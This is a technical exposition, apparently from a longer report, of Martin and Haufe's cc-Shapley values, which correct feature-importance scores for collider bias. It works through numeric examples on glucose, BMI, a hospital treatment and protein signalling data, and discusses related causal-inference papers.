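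However, the score for glucose doesn't measure a causal effect on diabetes. In this graph, diabetes raises glucose, so changing the glucose reading wouldn't affect the disease. In the terms of *Null importance*, glucose is causally irrelevant to diabetes but statistically relevant, both alone and together with the carbohydrate figure. Carbohydrates are also causally irrelevant, and they become statistically relevant only once glucose is known. A cc-Shapley value therefore measures how much we learn about the target by observing a feature when we set the context. If we set the feature too, every score in the breakfast example would be zero.

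When the expressions have no simple solution, Martin and Haufe compute them by simulation. They draw context values, set the context to these values in the structural causal model, and generate artificial records from the altered model. They then fit two programs to predict Y, one from the context alone and one from the context and X together. The importance of X is the difference between the two predictions. This method requires the model's equations, although observational data and the graph can be enough under conditions explained in the hospital-treatment case.

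### Why an unconnected feature always scores zero

The zero for carbohydrates is an instance of a general result. Suppose X is d-separated from Y with nothing held fixed, meaning that every path between them is blocked. X then has no importance in any set context. When nothing is held fixed, only a collider can block a path, so every path between X and Y must contain one. Martin and Haufe prove the result by showing that setting S can't open any of these paths, which we can check in four steps:

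1. Setting S erases arrows and adds none. Any path that survives was already in the original graph and still has its collider, K.
2. K is not in S. Two arrows point into K, whereas no arrow into S survives.
3. No member of S is a descendant of K, because a descendant would also need an arrow pointing into it.
4. Holding S at its chosen values therefore doesn't open the collision at K. X and Y remain independent, so E[Y | X, do(S)] = E[Y | do(S)] and I_do(S)(X) = 0.

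The cc-Shapley value is an average of zeros, so it is zero. When the context is observed instead of set, the arrows into S remain, and the argument fails at step 2 or 3. In the breakfast example, K is the glucose reading, and observing it opens the only path between carbohydrates and diabetes.

The result requires d-separation, which is stronger than independence in the data. Suppose X raises Y directly but lowers it by the same amount through a mediator M. X and Y may then be independent overall, but X gets a non-zero score when someone sets M, because only the direct effect remains. That seems reasonable, since X matters to anyone who can hold M fixed.

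### Why scoring each feature alone is not enough

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to ignore the context and use I_∅(X), the score of each feature by itself. No other feature is then held fixed, so no path through a collider can open. Martin and Haufe point out that several earlier remedies for suppression, including the one in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, essentially do this by refitting each feature to the target separately.

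But this discards the information that features give in combination. The two patients with a reading of 130 would both get 0.027 for glucose, although one almost certainly has diabetes and the other almost certainly doesn't.

A feature can score zero by itself and still be essential, as in the earlier example where the target was the product of two ±1 features. *Null importance* uses an equivalent example, the exclusive-or function. X₁ and X₂ are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Here I_∅(X₁) = 0 but I_{X₂}(X₁) = Y − ½. Nothing influences X₂, so setting it gives the same result as observing it. The cc-Shapley value of X₁ is half of I_{X₂}(X₁), or +¼ when the inputs differ and −¼ when they match.

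*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* tentatively requires an important feature to be associated with the target. This requirement correctly excludes carbohydrates, but it also wrongly excludes both inputs of the exclusive-or. The cc-Shapley value can distinguish the two cases because it uses the graph, in which X₁ has an arrow into Y and carbohydrates have no open path to diabetes.

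### A high BMI that seems to protect against diabetes

Breakfast had no connection with diabetes, so a reader with some medical knowledge would probably notice the mistake. Collider bias can also reverse the score of a feature that really does cause the target. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, the patient has fasted, and the doctor knows the patient's body mass index B, average blood sugar H and current glucose G. The equations are

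P(Y = 1 | B) = σ(−2 + 0.1(B − 25))

H = 5 + 10Y + 0.01B² + U_H

G = 90 + 20Y + B + 30σ(−0.5(H − 5)) + U_G

BMI averages 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and the two noise terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5. A higher BMI increases the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. But the ordinary Shapley values tended to be negative for patients with high BMIs, as if a high BMI protected them.

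The ordinary score averages over four contexts:

φ(B) = ⅓ I_∅(B) + ⅙ I_G(B) + ⅙ I_H(B) + ⅓ I_{G,H}(B)

The first term is positive for a high BMI, so the negative total must come from the other terms. BMI and diabetes both raise average blood sugar, H, which makes H a collider. Consider two patients with H = 17, one with a BMI of 25 and the other with a BMI of 35. At a BMI of 25, H would average 11.25 without diabetes and 21.25 with it, so the first patient has diabetes with probability 0.996. At a BMI of 35, H would average 17.25 without diabetes, so the second patient almost certainly does not have diabetes. Current glucose is another collider, and over part of its range it also makes a high BMI look protective.

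Setting G or H removes the problem. Neither variable affects BMI or diabetes, so setting either one doesn't change the relationship between BMI and diabetes. All four terms then equal I_∅(B), and the cc-Shapley value also equals I_∅(B) because the weights add up to 1. About 12.9% of this population has diabetes, so a BMI of 35 scores 0.269 − 0.129 = +0.14, and a BMI of 20 scores about −0.05.

This reversal shows what can happen, but it comes from hand-written equations in which BMI strongly influences blood sugar. Raising BMI from 25 to 35 increases H by 6, compared with 10 for diabetes itself. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

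Martin and Haufe also ran a broader test on 3,000 randomly generated linear models, each with eight features and a target. They compared the coefficient of one feature, X₁, with and without a second feature, X₂, as context. When X₂ acted mainly as a collider between X₁ and the target, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. They used an algorithm to infer the graphs from the data instead of supplying the true ones. Such inference is possible for linear models whose noise isn't normally distributed.

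Medical researchers have long debated a similar reversal in real data, known as the obesity paradox. Among patients with heart failure, coronary artery disease or type 2 diabetes, obese people seem to live longer. Illness is a possible collider here. If obesity and some other harmful factor both cause the disease, patients who aren't obese are more likely to have the other factor, which may shorten their lives. But *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* (Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues, 2016) concludes that this doesn't account for the whole paradox. Other proposed explanations are that severe illness makes some patients lose weight, that body fat helps patients through periods of poor nutrition, and that obese people are diagnosed earlier. An unexpected sign in an importance score is therefore a reason to look for a collider, but not proof of one.

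The correction also depends on the direction of the arrows. In the BMI simulation every variable has a direct link to every other, so the graph implies no independence that could be tested against the data. Suppose an analyst wrongly drew arrows from BMI and blood sugar into diabetes. Under that graph, E[Y | B, do(H)] equals E[Y | B, H], and at H = 17 a BMI of 35 would again look far safer than a BMI of 25. The method would reproduce the error it was designed to remove, and the analyst would report the result as causal.

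### Scores that no longer add up

Ordinary Shapley values divide the whole gap between a patient's predicted probability and the population average. For the patient with a reading of 130 and a 30-gram breakfast, the gap is 0.970 − 0.15 = 0.820, and the Shapley values of 0.396 and 0.424 add up to it. The cc-Shapley values are 0 and 0.424, so 0.396 of the gap is assigned to neither feature. For the patient who ate 90 grams, the gap is −0.148, but the cc-Shapley values add up to only −0.060.

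Martin and Haufe accept this drawback and argue that the correction works because it treats the feature and its context differently. The feature under study has to keep its non-causal associations with the target, or a consequence of the disease, such as glucose, would score zero. The context's non-causal associations with the target have to be removed, because otherwise carbohydrates would again be counted as important merely for removing noise from glucose.

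Their argument explains why the feature and its context must be treated differently, but not why the scores must add up to less than the prediction. A modified form of asymmetric Shapley values, one of the competing methods in the customer-retention case, gives carbohydrates zero and glucose the full 0.820.

The case for the Shapley weights is also weaker when the scores don't add up to the whole gap. Shapley's proof that only one formula is fair applies to scores that do, so it doesn't cover cc-Shapley values. Martin and Haufe keep the weights because they correspond to a random ordering of the features, which is a reasonable default for someone with no particular context in mind. But for a doctor who always asks about breakfast before reading the test result, I_do(C)(G) is more useful than the average.

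## Age and death when a hospital treatment is the context: the formula for importance, worked in numbers

In the breakfast example we knew every equation. Hospitals usually have only patient records and, at best, a causal graph that their doctors agree on. Martin and Haufe adapted the backdoor adjustment formula so that an analyst can calculate a feature's importance in a set context from the records and the graph alone.

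In an invented hospital, half the patients are severely ill (W = 1) and half are over 70 (X = 1), and the two are independent. The doctors are more likely to give a treatment S to patients who are old or severely ill, and the treatment lowers the risk of death Y:

P(treated) = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.4W

P(death) = 0.2 + 0.4W − 0.1S

The graph has four arrows: age → treatment, severity → treatment, severity → death and treatment → death. With 400 patients, the expected numbers are:

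| Group | Patients | Treated | Deaths among the treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or under, mild | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 70 or under, severe | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Over 70, mild | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Over 70, severe | 100 | 90 | 45 |

Of the 200 treated patients, 76 die (38.0%). Of the 140 treated patients over 70, 50 die (35.7%). The importance of being over 70 in the observed context of treatment is therefore 0.357 − 0.380 = −0.023, which makes old age look protective.

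The treatment is a collider between age and severity. Doctors treat many older patients because of their age, but a younger patient who gets the treatment is probably severely ill. Among the treated, 83% of the younger patients are severe cases, compared with 64% of the older ones.

Suppose the hospital treats everyone instead. Half the patients over 70 are then severe cases, as in the whole hospital, so both groups have a death rate of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.300. The importance of age in the set context is 0.300 − 0.300 = 0.

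This zero has a different explanation from the one for carbohydrates, which had no open path to diabetes. Age affects death here because older patients are treated more often, but setting the treatment removes this effect along with the collider bias. With no context, patients over 70 have a death rate of 33%, compared with 35% overall, so I_∅(X) = −0.02. If age and treatment are the only features scored, the cc-Shapley value of being over 70 is ½ × (−0.02) + ½ × 0 = −0.01, which reflects a real benefit of being treated more often.

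### The formula and its proof

Martin and Haufe state the formula in Lemma C.5 of their preprint. For a feature X, a context S and a set W of other measured features,

I_do(S)(X) = Σ_w E[Y | X, S, w] P(w | X) − Σ_w E[Y | S, w] P(w)

The lemma has two conditions:

- S affects neither X nor any variable in W.
- W blocks every backdoor path from S to Y, both on its own and together with X.

The hospital example meets both conditions of the backdoor criterion. Treatment changes neither age nor severity, and holding severity fixed blocks the only backdoor path, treatment ← severity → death, whether or not we also hold age fixed.

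The part after the minus sign is the ordinary adjustment formula for E[Y | do(S)]. We can derive the other part in three steps with the do-calculus rules from the drug case:

1. E[Y | x, do(s)] = Σ_w E[Y | x, do(s), w] P(w | x, do(s)), which splits the patients of age x by severity.
2. = Σ_w E[Y | x, s, w] P(w | x, do(s)), by Rule 2, because W and X together block the backdoor paths.
3. = Σ_w E[Y | x, s, w] P(w | x), because setting S changes neither X nor W, and so can't change how they are related.

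The formula uses the weights P(w | x) because we observe the feature and don't set it, so its value may tell us something about W. Age and severity are independent in this hospital, so P(w | x) equals P(w). Suppose instead that age affects severity, so that 70% of patients over 70 are severe cases, compared with 30% of the others. If the hospital treats everyone, the death rate is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.38 among patients over 70 and still 0.30 overall, so the importance of age is +0.08. Using P(w) in both parts would give zero, even though older patients are sicker. Observing the treatment would give only +0.011, because collider bias cancels most of the difference.

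W must work together with X, which rules out some sets that look adequate. In the lollipop story from the drug case, the path drug ← ward → lollipop ← depression → recovery is blocked until the lollipop is observed. Measuring the importance of getting a lollipop when the drug is set involves observing the lollipop, so an empty W leaves the path open. For a patient who got both a lollipop and the drug, the formula with an empty W gives 0.51 − 0.55 = −0.04. Putting depression in W blocks the path again. Of the patients with lollipops, 65% are depressed, so the correct score is 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.75 − 0.55 = −0.06. Lollipops don't affect recovery, but the score is negative because they are a sign of depression, which makes recovery less likely.

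### When the feature itself is a confounder

Age rarely affects the risk of death only through treatment. Let being over 70 add 5 percentage points:

P(death) = 0.2 + 0.4W − 0.1S + 0.05X

For treated patients over 70, the observed-context score is now 0.407 − 0.415 = −0.008. The score still has the wrong sign because the collider bias outweighs age's harmful effect. If the hospital treats everyone, the death rate is 0.350 among patients over 70 and 0.325 overall, so the set-context score is +0.025.

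The lemma no longer applies because age affects both treatment and death. This creates the backdoor path treatment ← age → death, which severity alone doesn't block. Holding age fixed blocks it, so the first part of the formula still gives the correct 0.350. The second part, Σ_w E[Y | S = 1, w] P(w), leaves age out. Among treated patients, 83% of the mild cases and 64% of the severe cases are over 70, so this part gives too much weight to older patients and comes to 0.337. The score would be +0.013, about half its true size.

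The repair is to average over age and severity jointly:

E[Y | do(s)] = Σ_{x′,w} E[Y | x′, s, w] P(x′, w)

Each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the patients, and their risks under treatment are 0.10, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.55. The average is 0.325, as it should be. The repaired version of the lemma requires only that W and X together block the backdoor paths and that S affects neither W nor X. When the original lemma applies, both versions give the same result, so an analyst can always use the repaired one.

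The repair also gives a check on the arithmetic. Because setting the treatment doesn't change anyone's age, E[Y | do(s)] is the average of E[Y | x, do(s)] over the ages in the population. For any fixed s, the importance scores must therefore average to zero. The repaired scores are +0.025 for patients over 70 and −0.025 for the others. Without the repair, they are +0.013 and −0.037, which average to −0.012.

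### A feature that the treatment changes

Neither version works for a feature that the treatment affects, such as a fever on the day after treatment. Setting the treatment changes who has a fever, so P(w | x, do(s)) no longer equals P(w | x), and the last step of the proof fails.

An analyst can still calculate the score if W blocks every backdoor path from the treatment to the fever as well as to death. The adjustment formula then gives the joint distribution of fever and death, from which

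E[Y | x, do(s)] = Σ_w E[Y | x, s, w] P(x | s, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x | s, w) P(w)

Suppose half the patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 70% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones, regardless of age. Treatment lowers the risk of fever from 20% to 10% in mild cases and from 80% to 70% in severe ones. Death depends on treatment and severity as in the original example, and is independent of fever given those two. If everyone is treated, 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 40% of patients have a fever, and 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 18% have a fever and die. The death rate among patients with a fever is 0.18/0.40 = 0.45, so the importance of fever is 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15. Martin and Haufe's formula gives +0.124 because it uses the mix of mild and severe cases among feverish patients in the current hospital, where many patients are untreated.

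### Contexts that need no adjustment

In many cases the score needs no adjustment set at all. According to Martin and Haufe's Lemma 3.3, if the context S affects neither X nor Y, then

I_do(S)(X) = I_∅(X)

Setting S changes only what S affects, so the relationship between X and Y stays the same and the context does not influence the score. For the same reason, we can drop any feature from a context if it affects neither X nor Y except through other features in the context, since those are already fixed.

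By this lemma, backdoor adjustment can't handle the breakfast example. Diabetes directly raises glucose, so the graph contains the arrow glucose ← diabetes. That arrow is itself a backdoor path from glucose to diabetes, the target. The path has no variable in the middle to hold fixed, so no adjustment set can block it, no matter how much the clinic measures. The same is true whenever the target directly causes the context.

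Using the formula anyway gives wrong answers. With an empty W, it reduces to the observed-context score and gives −0.175 for the patient who ate 90 grams, which is the error we wanted to remove. Adjusting for carbohydrates implies that about 38% of patients would have diabetes if a nurse wrote 130 on every chart, but the true figure would remain 15%. Glucose affects neither diabetes nor breakfast, so Lemma 3.3 gives the correct score for carbohydrates, I_do(G)(C) = I_∅(C) = 0.

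Lemma 3.4 describes when setting the context gives the same score as observing it, I_do(S)(X) = I_S(X). One sufficient condition is that no open backdoor path leads from S to X or from S to Y. Breakfast meets this condition as a context for glucose, because nothing in the graph affects what the patient eats. A treatment that the hospital assigned by lottery would also meet it.

The lemma also gives a condition for what Martin and Haufe call a "purely causal setup". The target Y must not affect X or S, and no variable outside X, S and Y may be a common cause of X and Y or of S and Y. The condition as stated in their preprint isn't sufficient, because it allows X itself to be a common cause of S and Y.

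A hospital with only three variables provides a counterexample. Half the patients are over 70. Doctors give a useless treatment to 70% of them and to 30% of the others. Whether treated or not, 40% of the patients over 70 die, compared with 20% of the others. Death affects nothing, and there are no other variables, so the condition holds. For a treated patient over 70,

I_S(X) = 0.40 − (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.40 − 0.34 = 0.06

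I_do(S)(X) = 0.40 − (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10

Treated patients are mostly old, so learning that one of them is over 70 is less surprising than it would be if everyone were treated. The part of the lemma about E[Y | X, do(S)] is still correct, because it holds age fixed. The error is in the last step of the proof, which equates E[Y | do(S)] with E[Y | S]. That step accounts for backdoor paths that come from the target or from an outside common cause, but not for the one through X. To fix this, the lemma needs the added condition that if X affects S, it affects Y only through S. Martin and Haufe's breakfast and BMI examples don't depend on the faulty case.

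The mistake matters because causes of the target often affect one another. Taken as printed, the lemma would imply that ordinary Shapley values and cc-Shapley values agree whenever there are only two features, the target affects neither of them and nothing is hidden. In the counterexample they differ:

| Treated patient over 70 | Ordinary Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.08 | 0.10 |
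| Treatment | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.12 |

This patient's risk is 0.10 above the average of 0.30. The cc-Shapley values add up to more than this difference, whereas in the breakfast example they added up to too little. The useless treatment also keeps a score of 0.02 under both methods. With no context, being treated is a sign of old age, and cc-Shapley values include such non-causal associations between a feature and the target by design.

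### Estimating the score with two regressions

When adjustment is needed, P(w | x) is the difficult quantity to estimate. Severity had two values, but a real adjustment set might include dozens of laboratory results, and their joint distribution at each age would be hard to model. Martin and Haufe give this as a reason for not using the formula in their own experiments.

An analyst can avoid modelling this distribution by fitting a second regression:

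1. Fit a model m(x, s, w) that predicts death from age, treatment and severity.
2. Change the treatment entry to s in every patient's record and calculate the predictions m(Xᵢ, s, Wᵢ).
3. Regress these predictions on age. The fitted value at age x estimates E[Y | x, do(s)].
4. Average the same predictions over all patients to estimate E[Y | do(s)], and subtract.

A regression on age estimates the average of its target among patients of each age. The severities of those patients already follow P(w | x), so step 3 averages over that distribution without needing an explicit formula for it. With two age groups, the second regression takes the mean of each group. In the version of the hospital where age is a confounder, the predictions under treatment average 0.35 for patients over 70, 0.30 for the others, and 0.325 overall. Step 4 alone produces the height of a partial dependence plot, so the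 method needs only one more regression than that plot does.

If the context has many possible values, repeating steps 2 and 3 for each one would be slow. The analyst can instead copy each record several times, give every copy a context value drawn independently of the patient's other features, and regress the predictions on age and the context value together.

The same two regressions appear in work on decision tools that can't use all the data available for training. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) considers hotlines where people report suspected child abuse. A call worker decides whether a case should be investigated, and a risk score based on past administrative records can help. What the caller says influences both the decision and the outcome, but the software can't process it during the call. The score therefore has to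 predict the outcome under a chosen decision from only some of the confounders. In this report's notation, that prediction is E[Y | X, do(S)]. Here X is the information the software can use during the call, and W is the rest of the confounders.

The usual practice is to train a model on the cases that received the decision, using only X. Coston and colleagues show that this creates a bias of

Σ_w E[Y | x, s, w] × [P(w | x, s) − P(w | x)]

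In the original hospital, 64.3% of treated patients over 70 are severe cases, compared with 50% of all patients over 70. As a result, the observed death rate is 0.357 instead of the correct 0.300. The bias is 0.10 × (0.357 − 0.5) + 0.50 × (0.643 − 0.5) = 0.057, and collecting more records doesn't reduce it.

The two-regression method removes this bias but depends heavily on the first model. In the upper bound that Coston and colleagues derive, the squared error of that model is added in full to the error of the final prediction. They therefore recommend a doubly robust version, which replaces the predictions in step 3 with

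m(Xᵢ, s, Wᵢ) + 1[Sᵢ = s] × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, s, Wᵢ)) / P(S = s | Xᵢ, Wᵢ)

The indicator 1[Sᵢ = s] is 1 for patients who had treatment s and 0 for everyone else. The correction is the same as in the job-training case, except that the analyst both averages the corrected values and regresses them on X. The bound then contains the product of the squared errors of the outcome model and the propensity model.

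Coston and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 variables, 400 of which were available for the final prediction. With the lasso, the mean squared error was 16.6 for the usual practice, 12.3 for the two regressions and 11.1 for the doubly robust version. With random forests, the usual practice did best when there was little confounding, because the forests' own errors were larger than the bias. The simpler method may therefore be more accurate for small datasets with a weak confounder.

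They also tested the methods on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The task was to predict which families would be offered services if the county investigated. Race and the allegations in the call were available for training but not for the final prediction. The estimated mean squared error fell from 0.290 with the usual practice to 0.249 with two regressions and 0.248 with the doubly robust version, and the last two are too close to separate. The county never learned what would have happened in the cases it didn't investigate, so these errors are also adjusted estimates and, like the predictions, depend on the records containing every confounder.

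The method works for averages but not for other summaries such as medians. Suppose 60% of patients stay in hospital for 2 days and 40%, all severe cases, stay for 12. The median stay is 2 days for mild cases and 12 for severe ones. Weighted by group size, these medians average 6, but the median for all patients is 2. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in order to estimate a range that is likely to contain each patient's outcome under a given treatment. Its method fits a single weighted regression for each quantile, weighting each treated patient by the inverse of their probability of being treated. Further weights allow the model to be trained in one hospital and used in another with a different mix of patients. This also assumes that patients with the same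 X would on average fare equally well under the treatment in both hospitals.

### Too few patients in one group

Both papers assume overlap, and the hospital example shows how much even a small score depends on it. Only 10 of the 400 patients are mild cases aged 70 or under who got the treatment, and their risk of death is 10%. There is a 35% chance that none of the 10 dies, in which case an analyst who used the raw death rate would estimate their risk as zero. Mild cases aged 70 or under, treated or not, make up a quarter of all patients, so the estimate of E[Y | do(S = 1)] would fall by 0.025. If the other groups died at their expected rates, the estimated importance of being over 70 would double from 0.025 to 0.050.

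Larger contexts make this worse. A context of five yes-or-no features has 32 combinations, and each one the analyst wants to evaluate has to occur among patients with every relevant value of X and W. Shapley values use all the contexts, including the largest.

### Simulating from a fitted model

Martin and Haufe call the simulation method from the breakfast case Algorithm 1. With real data, the analyst must first estimate the equations by regressing each variable on its direct causes in the graph. For a variable with a few categories, a classifier that outputs probabilities is enough. For a continuous variable, the analyst must also make an assumption about the noise, for example that it is added to the predicted value.

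In the hospital example, the analyst first estimates how common old age and severe illness are, how they affect treatment, and how age, illness and treatment affect death. The analyst then replaces the treatment equation with a coin flip, generates perhaps a million artificial patients, and compares predictions of death with and without age. With the correct equations and enough simulated patients, the result for a treated patient over 70 is again 0.350 − 0.325 = +0.025.

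The coin doesn't have to be fair, because nothing else affects the treatment in the altered model and so simulated patients who get it are like those who don't. Martin and Haufe draw context values from their joint distribution in the original model, but the results were practically indistinguishable when they drew each context feature independently. The choice of distribution can still affect accuracy in a finite simulation, because the models learn little about rare context values.

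Simulation doesn't require a separate adjustment set for each context. It also needs no new formula for features that the context affects, such as the fever, because the simulated fever responds to the treatment. It can handle a target that causes the context too, because replacing the glucose equation removes the arrow from diabetes to glucose.

A simulation, however, requires the whole model to be right, including the relationship between age and severity. The two-regression method needs only a good model of death and a set of variables that blocks the backdoor paths. It works however age and severity came to be related, even if a hidden factor influences both. If a hidden factor makes older patients sicker, but the simulation's graph treats age and severity as independent, the simulated patients over 70 will be too healthy. In the version where 70% of real patients over 70 are severe cases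 and age has no direct effect on death, the simulation would give age an importance of zero instead of +0.08. Comparing the simulated patients with the real ones before changing any equation would reveal this particular error.

Computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Martin and Haufe fit two models for every pair of a feature and a context. Ten features give 5,120 such pairs, and twenty give more than 10 million. The shortcuts reduce the computation because all the contexts that Lemma 3.3 covers share one score, and the models that predict the target from the context alone can be reused for several features. Martin and Haufe mention faster approximations for Shapley values and more advanced identification methods as possible improvements, but they didn't test either.

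## Proteins in human immune cells: importance scores when the graph itself is in doubt

We made up the hospital example, so we knew its graph. For their only test on real data, Martin and Haufe had to rely on a graph of proteins in human immune cells, and researchers still dispute some of its arrows.

The data come from a 2005 study by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 signalling molecules, mostly proteins, which pass messages inside a cell by acting on one another. They measured about 10,000 cells individually, whereas biologists usually get only averages over many cells. In some batches the researchers added a chemical to activate or inhibit a particular molecule, so the data include interventions as well as observations.

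*Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (Mooij and Heskes, 2013) describes a "consensus network" of 18 arrows that biologists had pieced together from many experiments over about two decades. Sachs and colleagues used an algorithm to infer a graph of 17 arrows from data on their own cells. Fourteen of these arrows match the consensus, one is reversed and two are new, while three consensus arrows are missing. A 17-arrow version has since become a standard benchmark for causal discovery, the inference of causal graphs from data.

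### Scores for one protein

Martin and Haufe took the protein PKA as the target and used seven other proteins as features, after dropping three molecules whose links Sachs and colleagues had reported with low confidence. They used a public version of the data that sorts each measurement into three levels, coded 0, 1 and 2. This version contains 5,400 cells, 1,800 of them without a targeted intervention, according to *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026).

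For each protein, Martin and Haufe trained a classifier to predict its level from its direct causes in the graph, leaving out cells in which a chemical had acted on that protein. Together the classifiers form a structural causal model. To fit the ordinary Shapley values, they simulated 10,000 cells from this model. For the cc-Shapley values, which set the context, they did the same with altered versions of the model. They then evaluated both scores on 10,000 new simulated cells.

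For the protein JNK, the ordinary Shapley and cc-Shapley values both resembled the no-context scores, but for P38 and PKC the two differed. Some cells with a high level of P38 got negative ordinary Shapley values. A high level of PKC on its own slightly raises the expected level of PKA, yet its ordinary values were mixed or negative. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the no-context scores and were slightly positive for high levels of PKC. Martin and Haufe attribute the difference to colliders on the paths between PKC and PKA.

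The correction should behave like this if the graph is right. But every score came from simulated cells, and Martin and Haufe didn't compare these scores with the measured interventions. They judged the scores by how closely they resembled the no-context scores, which is a weak test because a feature's importance can legitimately depend on its context.

The data would allow a more direct check that requires no graph. In one batch, a chemical activated PKC, which is roughly do(PKC = 2). Within that batch, the average PKA level of cells with high P38, minus the average for all cells, estimates the importance of P38 when PKC is set. The match to do(PKC = 2) is only rough because most of the chemicals changed a molecule's activity (how strongly it acts on other molecules), not its amount. Sachs and colleagues dealt with this by recording an inhibited molecule as "low" and an activated one as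 "high", regardless of the measured amount.

### Three thousand random models

Martin and Haufe's test on 3,000 random linear models, mentioned in the glucose case, did without a graph from experts. Each model has nine variables, including the target Y. They put the variables in random order, drew an arrow from each variable to each later one with probability 0.8, gave the arrows random strengths and generated 30,000 records. They then compared three regression coefficients for the feature X₁:

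- its coefficient when X₁ alone predicts Y
- its coefficient when X₁ and X₂ predict Y together
- its coefficient in the same two-variable regression after X₂ has been set at random

For an example in which X₂ is a collider, let X₁, Y and U be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X₂ = X₁ + Y + U. When we predict Y from X₁ alone, the coefficient of X₁ is 0. When we also observe X₂, the best prediction of Y is ½(X₂ − X₁), so the coefficient of X₁ becomes −½. If we instead set X₂ at random, it carries no information about Y, and the coefficient of X₁ returns to 0.

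The random models contain many paths, so Martin and Haufe multiplied the arrow strengths along each path to judge how much X₂ acted as a collider. When X₂ acted almost only as a collider, the coefficients usually followed the pattern in this example.

They found the graphs with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that relies on noise that isn't normally distributed. Suppose A and U are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and B = A + U. If we predict B from A, the error is U, which is independent of A. If we predict A from B, the best line is B/2 and the error is (A − U)/2. This error depends on B, since it is 0 when B is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when B is 0. The error is independent of the predictor only when we predict B from A, so the arrow must run from A to B. If A and U were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions.

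The random models suit this algorithm perfectly because every relationship is linear, the noise isn't normal, no variables are hidden and the records are plentiful. The test therefore supports the correction for collider bias, but it gives little indication of how often an analyst could recover the graph of a real cell.

### One missing arrow and one reversed arrow

Suppose a protein X affects both a context protein S and the target Y, and S also affects Y. X is high in half the cells. S is high in 80% of the cells with high X and in 20% of the others. If we code high as 1 and low as 0, the average of Y for given values of S and X is 0.2 + 0.2S + 0.4X.

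The correct graph has the backdoor path S ← X → Y, so we adjust for X:

E[Y | do(S = 1)] = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

E[Y | do(S = 0)] = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40

Setting S to high raises the target by 0.20. When S is set to high, the importance of a high X is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

Now suppose the analyst's graph lacks the arrow X → S. It then has no backdoor path, the empty adjustment set seems valid, and the formula reduces to the observed averages:

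E[Y | S = 1] = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72

E[Y | S = 0] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28

If the graph instead has the arrow reversed, S → X, X looks like a mediator. Under the backdoor criterion, the analyst can't adjust for it and ends up with the same two averages.

| Analyst's graph | Adjust for X? | Effect of S | Importance of high X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| X → S missing | Seems unnecessary | 0.44 | 0.08 |
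| X → S reversed | Seems forbidden | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The two mistakes are equally harmful here, but the missing arrow is easier to detect. Without it, the graph implies that X and S are independent, which the 80%/20% split refutes. An analyst might also adjust for X to gain precision, and would then get the right answer despite the wrong graph. The reversed arrow leaves all three variables linked, so observational data can't contradict the graph, as in the BMI example. To detect the error, someone has to set S and see whether X changes.

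### How well the reference graph fits the cells

The protein data include an experiment of this kind, in which Sachs and colleagues inhibited the protein Mek. The level of the protein Raf changed strongly, although the arrow in the consensus network goes from Raf to Mek. Mooij and Heskes therefore got the arrow Mek → Raf when they inferred a graph without cycles. They also mention two other explanations: Raf and Mek may affect each other, or the inhibitor may act on more than Mek.

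When they allowed cycles, they found evidence of feedback between Mek and PKC, between Akt and Erk, and between Mek and PKA, a pair that includes Martin and Haufe's target. *backShift* (2015), which uses a different method, reports feedback between PKC and JNK. Backdoor adjustment assumes a graph without cycles, so if two proteins affect each other, a single arrow between them would be wrong whichever way it pointed.

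Mooij and Heskes also compared how well different graphs fit the measurements. The consensus network fit worst under all five sets of assumptions they tried, and the graph from Sachs and colleagues came second to Mooij and Heskes's own. That graph had an advantage because they chose it to fit these data.

Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, asked whether the consensus network fits better than chance. They tested the independences it implies on 853 cells from the observational data, and 8% failed. Then they shuffled the names of the molecules, keeping the pattern of arrows, and counted the failures again. Only about 3% of the shuffled graphs did at least as well as the original.

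The consensus network is therefore better than a random one, which Eulig and colleagues admit may seem a low bar. Their count also can't be used to detect an unnecessary arrow, because adding an arrow never implies a new independence. For example, the consensus network contains Mek → Erk, but Mooij and Heskes saw no dependence between the two proteins in the data they plotted.

*Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (Chen, Shen and Pan, 2026) tests individual links on which the consensus network and the Sachs graph disagree. In 1,755 cells, all four of its methods supported Erk → Akt, one of the two new arrows in the Sachs graph. None supported the other new arrow, PKC → PKA, or either of the two consensus links tested.

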